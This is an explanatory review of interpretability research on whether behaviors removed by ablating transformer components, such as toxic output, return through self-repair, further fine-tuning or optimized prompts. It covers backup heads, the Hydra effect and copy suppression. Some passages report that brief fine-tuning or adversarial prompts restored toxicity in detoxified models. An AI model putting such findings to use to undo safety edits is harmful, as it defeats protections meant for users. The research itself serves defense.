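# Whether Behaviors Removed by Ablating Model Components Return Under Fine-Tuning or Adversarial Prompting

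## What it means to remove a behavior by editing a component

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. A transformer has many separate parts whose outputs add up, so researchers can switch off a few of them and see what the model stops doing. They do this partly to learn what each part contributes, and partly to remove unwanted behavior, such as abusive language or word-for-word recital of training text, by disabling the parts behind it. The behavior may come back, however, after further training or in response to certain prompts. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) can train it further, and no developer can foresee every prompt that users will type.

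### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One Llama model, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that makes ablation easy to picture. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from ("reads") the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

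Two kinds of part do the adding. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another; several run side by side in each layer, and their outputs sum. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and consist of neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write the output of an MLP layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i ,$$

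where $v_i$ is a fixed vector stored in the weights and $m_i(x)$ is a number that depends on the current input. Each neuron adds its own vector to the stream, scaled up or down. Values like $m_i(x)$, which the model computes afresh for every text, go by the name of activations, as opposed to weights.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix and gets a score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. To measure how firmly a model holds to an answer, researchers often subtract the logit of a wrong answer from that of the right one. The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who traced how 26 attention heads let the small model GPT-2 Small finish a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John are out shopping and the text says that John handed a drink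 to someone, the next word should be "Mary". The logit difference here is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}).$$

*MURANO* (2026), a software package for such experiments, reports an average logit difference of 3.484 for GPT-2 Small on sentences of this kind. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John", because probabilities grow exponentially with logits.

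*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons to use the difference between the two names' logits instead of the probability of "Mary". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, and the logits are close to a linear function of the residual stream, so each head contributes roughly the same amount whatever the other heads do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can also rise because the wrong name's logit fell, which may happen when an edit merely damages the model.

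### Switching a component off

Here, a component is any part of a model that researchers can edit on its own: an attention head, an MLP neuron, a single weight, a direction in activation space, or an edge (a connection that carries one part's output to another). A circuit is the set of components that together produce a behavior. Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input.

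There are several candidates for that value. Zero ablation uses zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another, randomly chosen input. If $A(x)$ is the component's output on input $x$, the replacements are

$$0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[A(X')], \qquad A(X'),$$

with $X'$ drawn independently of $x$.

The choice of replacement value strongly affects how much damage an ablation appears to do. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes between deleting the information a component would have passed to later layers and "spoofing" those layers, where the replacement value carries false information or puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. To estimate how much damage comes from spoofing, the paper searches for the constant replacement value that hurts the model least and compares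 it with other methods on the Mary-and-John task. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured with those three methods therefore came from the replacement value. A behavior's disappearance after an ablation is poor evidence that the mechanism behind it is gone, because the behavior can also disappear when later layers receive bad input.

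Mean and resample ablation are gentler, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both delete only the information that varies across the dataset and preserve whatever is constant. An average taken over only toxic comments would keep whatever those comments have in common. They also distinguish ablating a whole component, which changes the input of everything downstream, from ablating one edge, which changes the input of a single receiver. Scores for how well a known circuit explains a behavior changed markedly when they varied such details.

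Many features of a text do not sit in one head or neuron. They correspond to a direction in the stream, to which many components contribute. Directional ablation removes that direction: for a unit vector $\hat r$, it replaces the stream $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r .$$

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) examined a direction that tracks how positive or negative a text is. Projecting it out at every layer and token made three language models worse at classifying sentiment. Removing random directions of equal size as a control lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 percentage points, so the loss was specific to the sentiment direction.

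### Edits at inference and edits in the weights

An ablation can change a component's output while the model runs, or it can change the model's weights. The appendix of *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the first kind, which multiplies each component's output by a gate of either 1 or 0. A gate of 0 removes the component's contribution at every token and leaves all learned parameters unchanged.

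Pruning, the second kind, sets chosen weights or neurons to zero in the model itself. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that pruning redundant attention heads made models recite far fewer memorized training passages, while their score on the benchmark used to pick the heads held steady or improved. Pruning random heads also reduced recitation but badly damaged the model. GPT-2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 10.08 to 146.82.

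Directional ablation comes in both forms. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) sets them side by side: subtract the direction from each contribution to the stream as the model runs, or alter every matrix that writes to the stream so that it can no longer write along $\hat r$,

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W .$$

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, for a single component, the two routes give exactly the same values everywhere in the network, so no test of ordinary behavior could distinguish them.

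Gating a component leaves its original weights intact, so anyone who has them can run the model without the gate. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classes such interventions as external filters for this reason. Pruning sets weights to zero, so there is no gate to remove, but the zeros are ordinary parameters. Fine-tuning (further training, usually on a small dataset) can move them away from zero unless the trainer holds them fixed.

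### Twelve cuts in GPT-2 Small

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) used ablation throughout as a repair, to try to remove toxic language from GPT-2 Small. This 2019 model is tiny by present standards, and small enough to map completely.

They represented GPT-2 Small as a graph. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads and one MLP, which together with the input and output makes 158 nodes. The residual stream is a sum, so each node's input has one term from each earlier node, and each term counts as an edge. Heads in the same layer cannot affect one another, so they have no edges between them. Every other pair of nodes is connected, which gives 11,611 edges.

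Which of them should go? The search looked for a set of edges $E$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{train}}) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(G_{-E}, D_{\text{behavior}}) \;+\; \lambda\,R(E),$$

where $G_{-E}$ is the model with those edges ablated and $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss, a number that is low when the model predicts a text well. The first term keeps the loss low on ordinary text, for which they used 10,000 samples of web pages. The second raises it on toxic text, taken from comments on a 4chan board that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 out of 1 for toxicity. The third penalizes the number of cuts.

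Trying every subset of 11,611 edges is impossible, so they let each edge be partly cut. An edge from node $A$ got a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the receiving node saw

$$w\,v_A + (1-w)\,\mu_A ,$$

a blend of $A$'s real output $v_A$ and its ablated value $\mu_A$. All weights started at 1. Gradient descent adjusted them while the penalty on cuts grew, which first let the mask find cuts that worked and then forced it to give up the less useful ones. At the end they rounded every weight to 0 or 1. With zero ablation, 12 cuts remained; a second run with mean ablation ended with 84.

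In the evaluation, each model continued toxic prompts, and another classifier scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" are those on which the unedited model scored above 0.9.

| GPT-2 Small | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
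| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting 12 of the 11,611 edges reduced mean toxicity from 0.453 to 0.328, and from 0.944 to 0.567 on the worst prompts, with almost no harm to performance elsewhere. The fine-tuned model in the last row trained on the same objective without the penalty on cuts, and could change all its weights. It reduced toxicity more than the cuts did, nearly eliminating toxic output, but it also did more damage. Its loss on ordinary sentences that came after toxic ones rose from 4.617 to 7.402, so it had apparently learned to predict text badly whenever toxic text appeared.

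Li and colleagues define a behavior as a distribution of inputs and outputs on which the model has low loss. They consider a behavior removed when the edited model has high loss on that distribution (efficacy) and no higher loss than before on any behavior that does not overlap with it (specificity).

Under that definition, the twelve cuts achieved little. On the toxic passages that the original model predicted best, they raised the loss only from 4.435 to 4.486, whereas fine-tuning raised it to 13.020. The ablated model wrote toxic text less often but could still predict it about as well as before.

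The larger gap is that the definition doesn't require the removal to last. Both criteria apply to one fixed model and to inputs from stated distributions, so an edit can satisfy them even if a few steps of training would undo it or a strange prompt would get around it. The experiments tested neither possibility. Li and colleagues count it as an advantage that edge ablation preserves most of the model's internal workings, which fine-tuning might reorganize. This helps researchers who want to keep understanding the model, but it is a drawback for durability because most of what produced the toxic text is still there.

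Detoxification has since moved to larger models. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each attention head is to be both necessary and sufficient for toxic output. It then either steers the top-ranked heads during generation or fine-tunes them. The paper calls the fine-tuned version permanent because it needs no steering during generation, but this does not imply that the change would survive further training.

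### How a behavior comes back

A behavior can return immediately after an ablation, with no further change to the model or the prompt. When an ablation removes one term from the stream, every later component receives a different input, and some of them change their output in ways that partly compensate for the missing term. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts it, the behavior "partly survives". In the Mary-and-John task, the three best-known heads copy the right name into the answer, yet *MURANO* found that mean ablation of all three raised the logit difference slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520.

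The other two routes need someone to act, either by training the model further, which can change the weights, or by using a different kind of prompt, which can reach the behavior by a path that the edit left open. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, measured both on GPT-2 Medium, though the models had been detoxified by fine-tuning, not ablation. One common method, DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), had lowered toxicity from 0.513 to 0.224. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised it to 0.357. Prompts optimized against the DPO model, without further training, raised it to 0.660, above the original 0.513. With their own method, which tries to erase the internal difference between toxic and harmless text, toxicity started at 0.206 and rose less,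 to 0.294 after fine-tuning and 0.208 under optimized prompts.

Four terms distinguish these outcomes. *Suppression* means that the behavior no longer appears in ordinary use, but the mechanism or information behind it remains. A well-studied case is the use of DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the vectors that promote toxic words had not changed after training, and that the model had learned to avoid using them. Yang and colleagues later showed that reduced activation of the toxic neurons explains only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement across four models. Small shifts across all the MLP neurons account for the rest.

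*Rerouting* means that components other than the ablated ones produce the behavior again. *Regrowth* means that training has restored the ablated components themselves. If a gate holds a head's output at zero throughout fine-tuning, the behavior can return only by rerouting, even if the head's weights change. After pruning, either can happen, and an experimenter has to look inside the model to find out which did.

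*Durable removal* sets a demanding standard. The behavior must be no easier to bring back than it would be to teach to a comparable model that never had it. Almost any model will produce toxic text after enough training on toxic text, so a return under fine-tuning does not by itself show that an edit failed. The edit fails this standard if the edited model learns the behavior faster than the comparable model does.

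A model's answers do not reveal whether it lacks a fact or only suppresses it. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) showed this by building models whose state was known in advance. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, then made suppressed versions by training only the upper layers to stop answering, which left the facts in the frozen lower layers. He compared these with versions that had never learned the facts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' answers distinguished the two kinds with a score of only 0.51 to 0.58. Measurements of internal activations and of how quickly the models relearned scored between 0.65 and 1.00. The probabilities behind the answers also distinguished them, without access to the models' internals, because the suppressed models assigned the forgotten birthplace a far lower probability than the never-taught models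 did.

Yoon and colleagues are stricter still and would reserve the word "unlearning" for edits that leave a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a middle category between suppression and true forgetting, for edits that weaken the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it. Both approaches require a reference model that never had the behavior. Such a model is easy to produce for invented birthplaces but not for toxicity, because nobody can list all the training text that contributed to toxicity. Li and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in their own setting.

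## How other components compensate within one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a model, from the input text to the logits for the next token. In self-repair, later components compensate for an ablation during the same run. Researchers first saw this in the Mary-and-John task, which they call indirect object identification (IOI) because the missing word is the indirect object, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary."

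### The IOI circuit and its backup heads

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small completes such a sentence in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information to steer later heads' attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

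Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the model's loss when the prediction is wrong.

Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly affected the output, they found new ones doing the copying, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these already resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied "John".

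Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation more closely in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which presents a method for finding such backups. On their sentences, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' combined contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise was keeping the logit difference high, they ablated the name movers again while fixing the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This was only about half of what the backups had added, so something else in the model probably compensated for the frozen backups.

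The exact loss depends on the sentences and on the replacement value. *MURANO* reports a slight gain after mean ablation of the same three heads, which fits the same pattern because later components can slightly overcompensate.

### Direct effect and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separated two ways of measuring how much a component matters. Let $\ell(a, m)$ be the logit of the answer when the component outputs $a$ and everything downstream of it outputs $m$. An ablation replaces $a$ with $\tilde a$. If the downstream components are free to react, their outputs change to $\tilde m$. Counting a loss as positive, the two measures are

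$$\text{direct effect} = \ell(a, m) - \ell(\tilde a, m),$$

$$\text{total effect} = \ell(a, m) - \ell(\tilde a, \tilde m).$$

The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the answer without passing through later components. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can compute this effect by applying the final matrix to the component's output, without ablating anything. To measure the total effect, they must ablate the component and run the model again.

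One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two, since an ablation also deprives later components of something they may need. In practice it is often smaller, and the gap is the self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect} = \ell(\tilde a, \tilde m) - \ell(\tilde a, m).$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so later components make up the other 0.3. This compensation is negative if ablating a helpful head lowers the logit by more than the head's direct effect. Later components then do worse without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

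Ablating a component can have a total effect near zero for two different reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. Suppose a component contributes 1 to the output. If a later component always contributes the exact opposite, the output is 0 both before and after the ablation. If the later component instead contributes 0 while the original is intact and 1 when it is missing, the output is 1 both before and after. The later component in the first case is a counterweight, which stops making an existing contribution after the ablation, while the one in the second case is a backup, which starts making a new one. Much of the later disagreement is about which of these happens in real models.

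### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts. They used 15 of these alternative prompts because any single replacement gave a noisy result.

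In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In a footnote, they conceded that the name is not quite accurate, because sometimes only one head grows and the replacement usually compensates only partly for the loss.

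Late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model, many of them lowered the logit of the most likely answer. Ablating the attention layer reduced support for that answer, and the MLPs then lowered its logit less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the compensating attention layer's larger contribution and the MLPs' weaker suppression together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

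After ablations in early layers, much of the compensation came from other attention layers. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLPs that had been suppressing the answer and now suppressed it less. Compensation also tracked the lost direct effect most closely at this layer, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variation.

It is unclear why training produces a model that can compensate for damage that does not occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, so that the rest learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They conjectured that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor redundancy.

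### Single heads on ordinary text

Tasks involving names and facts are narrow, and a whole layer is a lot to remove, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, a small research model, they resample-ablated each head across a million tokens of the model's training data. They repeated the measurement on models from other families, including GPT-2 and Llama. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect, since most heads matter on few tokens.

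Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every family. The repair was partial on average, so ablating such a head still lowered the correct token's logit, but by less than the head's direct effect. The amount also varied widely by token. For the same head, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, so the model predicted the second token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no simple rule, such as a fixed percentage, would describe self-repair, and that it probably had no single mechanism. They identified two mechanisms that contribute.

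Normalization is the more surprising of them, because it is hardly a component at all. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's own length. Heads that favor the same answer tend to push the stream in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and nothing else reacts, the logit changes by

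$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take some invented numbers. The correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, without any head or neuron having done anything differently.

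This happens in real models. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They capped extreme values to get that figure and advise treating it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a measurement.

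The other mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, resembles what McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLPs, but at the scale of neurons. If a head contributes $x$ to a logit and a neuron that depends on the head contributes $-0.7x$, the head's direct effect is $x$, but the pair adds only $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's $-0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the other $0.7x$ shows up as self-repair.

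A few neurons do much of the self-repair at any one token. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active neuron made up for at least 10% of an ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But these neurons differ from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons shifted slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out. Ablating a short, fixed list of neurons would leave most of the self-repair in place.

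Rushing and Nanda also offer a tentative explanation for why later components can take over from ablated ones, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers each refine a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. An early head that performs a function also writes a signal to the stream that the function is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head with the same ability performs the function instead. In support, they found that the IOI backup heads began copying names when given the stream that the name movers normally receive. They also saw backup heads copying names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. As evidence against the hypothesis, they note that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, do not seem to have replacements.

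### Copy suppression

For one head in GPT-2 Small, researchers have worked out in some detail why an ablation leads to compensation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies head 7 in layer 10, one of the two negative name movers. On the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word already in the sentence. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, making "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text remained.

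In the IOI task, the name movers copy the correct answer, "Mary", and the head attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. If the name movers are ablated, the head suppresses "Mary" less, which restores part of the logit lost to the ablation. The two negative heads together account for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

Backup heads account for much of the rest, but they respond differently:

| | While the name movers copy "Mary" | After ablation of the name movers |
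|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to "Mary" more, and lower its logit | Attend to "Mary" less, and lower its logit less |
| Backup heads | Attend to "Mary" less | Attend to "Mary" more, and raise its logit |

The signal that triggers the backup heads is less clear. McDougall and colleagues removed from the name movers' output only the direction that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most backup heads barely reacted, so they must respond to some other part of that output.

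### Does compensation start when something breaks?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that compensating components are always connected to the ablated one, with a fixed strength, and that ablation only reveals the connection. The terms "backup" and "self-repair" suggest instead a reserve that stays inactive until something fails. An ordinary ablation compares only the intact and ablated states, so a component that switches on at a threshold can look the same as one that responds in proportion. Telling them apart requires testing partial ablations.

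The paper creates these settings with pairs of prompts. Each pair asks whether a statement is true or false, and the two statements differ only in the fact they assert. Let $a$ be the activation of an important component on the prompt under study and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. With $m$ as their midpoint and $\Delta = a' - a$, the experimenter sets the component to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta .$$

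The number $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the component has its normal value, at $\lambda = 0$ it sits halfway and carries no information about true or false, and at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from the opposite prompt. For each dose, the experimenter measures how much a downstream component $r$ contributes to the correct verdict. The proposed law is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda .$$

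Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the important component carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the coupling between them. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that $r$ contributes more as the signal weakens, and the paper calls such a component a counterweight. A component with positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes the signal along.

An example with invented numbers shows the consequences for ordinary ablations. An important neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 1 and $a(\lambda) = 1 + 2\lambda$. The neuron's average activation over a dataset is 2. A downstream neuron has $\text{own}_r = -1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$.

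| Intervention (invented numbers) | Neuron set to | Dose $\lambda$ | Downstream contribution, $-1 - 2\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Swap with the partner's value | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Mean ablation appears to trigger 1 unit of compensation and zero ablation 3 units, although the downstream neuron follows the same rule throughout. Under the swap, the neuron even seems to switch from counteracting the ablated component to compensating for its loss. In real data, the size of the change made by a mean or zero ablation also varies from prompt to prompt, which may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

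### The evidence for a standing coupling

In each of four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the true-or-false verdict. The researchers had listed other components whose weights make words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake" more or less likely, and 81 of these were downstream of the important neurons. The slope $\gamma_r$ differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though that ratio reflects how the researchers drew up the list.

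One of the clearest cases is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that raises the logit of "wrong". Its contribution went from −2.1 in the intact model to +1.1 when the important neurons' values were swapped for those from the opposite prompt. It then restored 17% of what the swap removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. The corresponding neuron in Llama moved only from −0.10 to about +0.04, so the amount of compensation varies greatly between models.

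The researchers tested the straight line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then measuring at ½ and −½. The line explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model (a held-out $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91). The coupling strength $\gamma_r$ tended to be larger when a downstream component's input weights more closely matched the direction that the important neuron writes. The same compensation occurred in these models before instruction tuning, so it dates from pretraining.

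The paper then applied the test to the IOI circuit, varying the dose of the two name movers in layer 9. This intervention can affect ten of the circuit's heads, all in later layers. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head was the strongest, with a slope of −0.886, seven times the next largest. The other negative name mover at first responded nonlinearly. It depended on the copy-suppression head, and its response became linear once the researchers controlled that head as well.

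This is good evidence that much compensation is graded and present before any ablation, but weaker evidence for the exact law. The doses of ½ and −½ lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them is interpolation, and the paper's appendix shows that a slightly curved line fits them better. Past $\lambda = -1$, the response levels off and the straight line no longer fits. The measurements are also averages over roughly 500 to 600 prompt pairs per model, so they would look smooth even if a neuron switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt.

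A component that counts as a "counterweight" may also already be helping in the intact model. A negative slope means only that the component would contribute more without the signal. One attention direction in Mistral adds about 0.22 to the verdict in the intact model and still counts as a counterweight. The paper lists five of the seven IOI heads as backup name movers, and Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group already favor the right name before any ablation. "Releasing its opposition" describes such heads poorly. It would be more accurate to say that the name movers suppress them, and that they do more as the name movers do less. Gong and colleagues saw the same gradual change when they removed one, two and then three name movers.

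The new account fits copy suppression and anti-erasure very well, because in both cases a component does push against the answer in the intact model. For backup heads, it mainly corrects the idea that they act like a switch. Two more heads on the paper's list of backups showed no measurable response, and all the evidence outside IOI comes from a single true-or-false task measured at one token. Whether the law holds when a model writes whole sentences is an open question.

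### The dispute over normalization

Rushing and Nanda put normalization's share of the compensation at around 30%, while *Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives an upper bound of 4.5%. These figures don't conflict because they measure different things.

The 30% is the share of an ablated head's direct effect that normalization restores by magnifying whatever remains in the stream. The 4.5% is a share of the change in one downstream neuron's contribution. It is the highest value among three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, at doses far outside the natural range. At a full swap, the largest share was 0.6%. Normalization also cannot fully explain the changes in these neurons' contributions, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number and so cannot turn −2.1 into +1.1.

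The interventions also differed. Rushing and Nanda deleted a head's contribution, which tends to shorten the residual stream vector. The later experiments swapped one natural value for another, which sometimes lengthened it. According to the later paper's appendix, normalization has a real effect when researchers delete a component, and the paper's own audit does not carry over to that case. The 4.5% figure is therefore no reason to discard the earlier estimate.

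Gong and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting the name movers. When they repeated the ablations with the normalization divisors fixed at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. Normalization therefore adds to self-repair after a deletion but does not create the backups.

### What compensation means for removing a behavior

On either account, the capacity to compensate is already in the weights at the time of the edit, so it needs no further training. Self-repair is therefore the easiest kind of recovery to detect, because it appears the first time anyone runs the edited model. Li and colleagues measured the total effect of cutting twelve edges on toxicity, so the drop they found already includes any compensation. Researchers who choose components by their direct effect may overestimate how much the behavior will shrink.

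How much of a behavior survives ablation varies widely. The backups and negative heads in GPT-2 Small preserve nearly all of the IOI behavior. Chinchilla's middle layers recovered about 70% of a lost logit, and compensation for single heads in other models was partial and erratic. An ablation therefore usually still weakens the behavior. These results all come from abilities that help a model predict text, such as recalling facts or tracking names, rather than from behaviors that someone wanted to remove. Toxic language may have more or fewer backups than name copying.

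An effective edit has to include any backups. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and the backup heads together, the damage was 1.9 times the summed damage from the separate ablations.

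## Why one ablation can miss backup components

The obvious way to choose components for an edit is to ablate each one alone and remove those whose loss does the most damage. Backups do badly on this test, because the model hardly uses them while the primary components are in place. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's heads this way on the IOI task, none of the eight documented backup heads came in the top twenty. Their measurements of the logit difference, which was 2.57 in the intact model, show how misleading separate ablations can be:

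| Heads ablated | Sum of losses when ablated one at a time | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group can compensate for the loss of the other, which is why the joint loss is 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses. Even the joint ablation, which removed every documented backup, left about half of the logit difference, and the model still chose the right name in 71% of sentences.

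### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that better measurement of single components cannot always solve this problem. Their proof uses a toy model with a primary set $P$ and two other components, $B$ and $N$. Each has the value 1 when present and 0 when ablated, and the output is

$$\text{output} = P + (1 - P)\,B .$$

$B$ is a backup that matters only when $P$ is missing. $N$ does not appear in the formula, so it never matters.

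| Ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| $B$ | 1 |
| $N$ | 1 |
| $P$ | 1 |
| $P$ and $B$ | 0 |
| $P$ and $N$ | 1 |

In the intact model, $B$ and $N$ both have activation 1, and ablating either one leaves the output unchanged. Small changes to either also have no effect. The slope of the output with respect to $B$ is $1 - P = 0$, so methods that estimate importance from gradients miss $B$ too. Any score computed for one component at a time from its activation, ablation effect and gradient must therefore be the same for $B$ and $N$, which differ only once $P$ is removed.

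The result applies when backups are fully dormant and scores treat each component separately. Real backups are seldom fully dormant, and a score may also use relations between components, so experiments are needed to measure how often scores from an intact model miss backups in practice.

### Scoring components by growth

The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, measures each candidate twice. Let $z(M)$ be the model's logits after ablation of the set $M$, with $z(\varnothing)$ for the intact model. For a primary set $S$ and a candidate $u$, the two effects are

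$$\delta(u) = z(\varnothing) - z(u), \qquad \delta(u \mid S) = z(S) - z(S, u),$$

and the score is the growth in size from one to the other:

$$\text{score}(u) = E[\delta(u \mid S)] - E[\delta(u)] .$$

The size $E$ of a change in logits is a variance. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$ in the intact model and its logit changes by $\delta_i$, then

$$E[\delta] = \text{average over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i .$$

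The formula gives more weight to changes to likely tokens and no weight to a shift that raises all logits equally, since that shift doesn't change the probabilities. The formula doesn't require a correct answer, so the method can run on unlabeled prompts. In the toy model, $B$ gets a positive score and $N$ gets zero.

The subtraction separates backups from heads that always matter. Those heads have a large effect both before and after $S$ is removed, so their scores are near zero.

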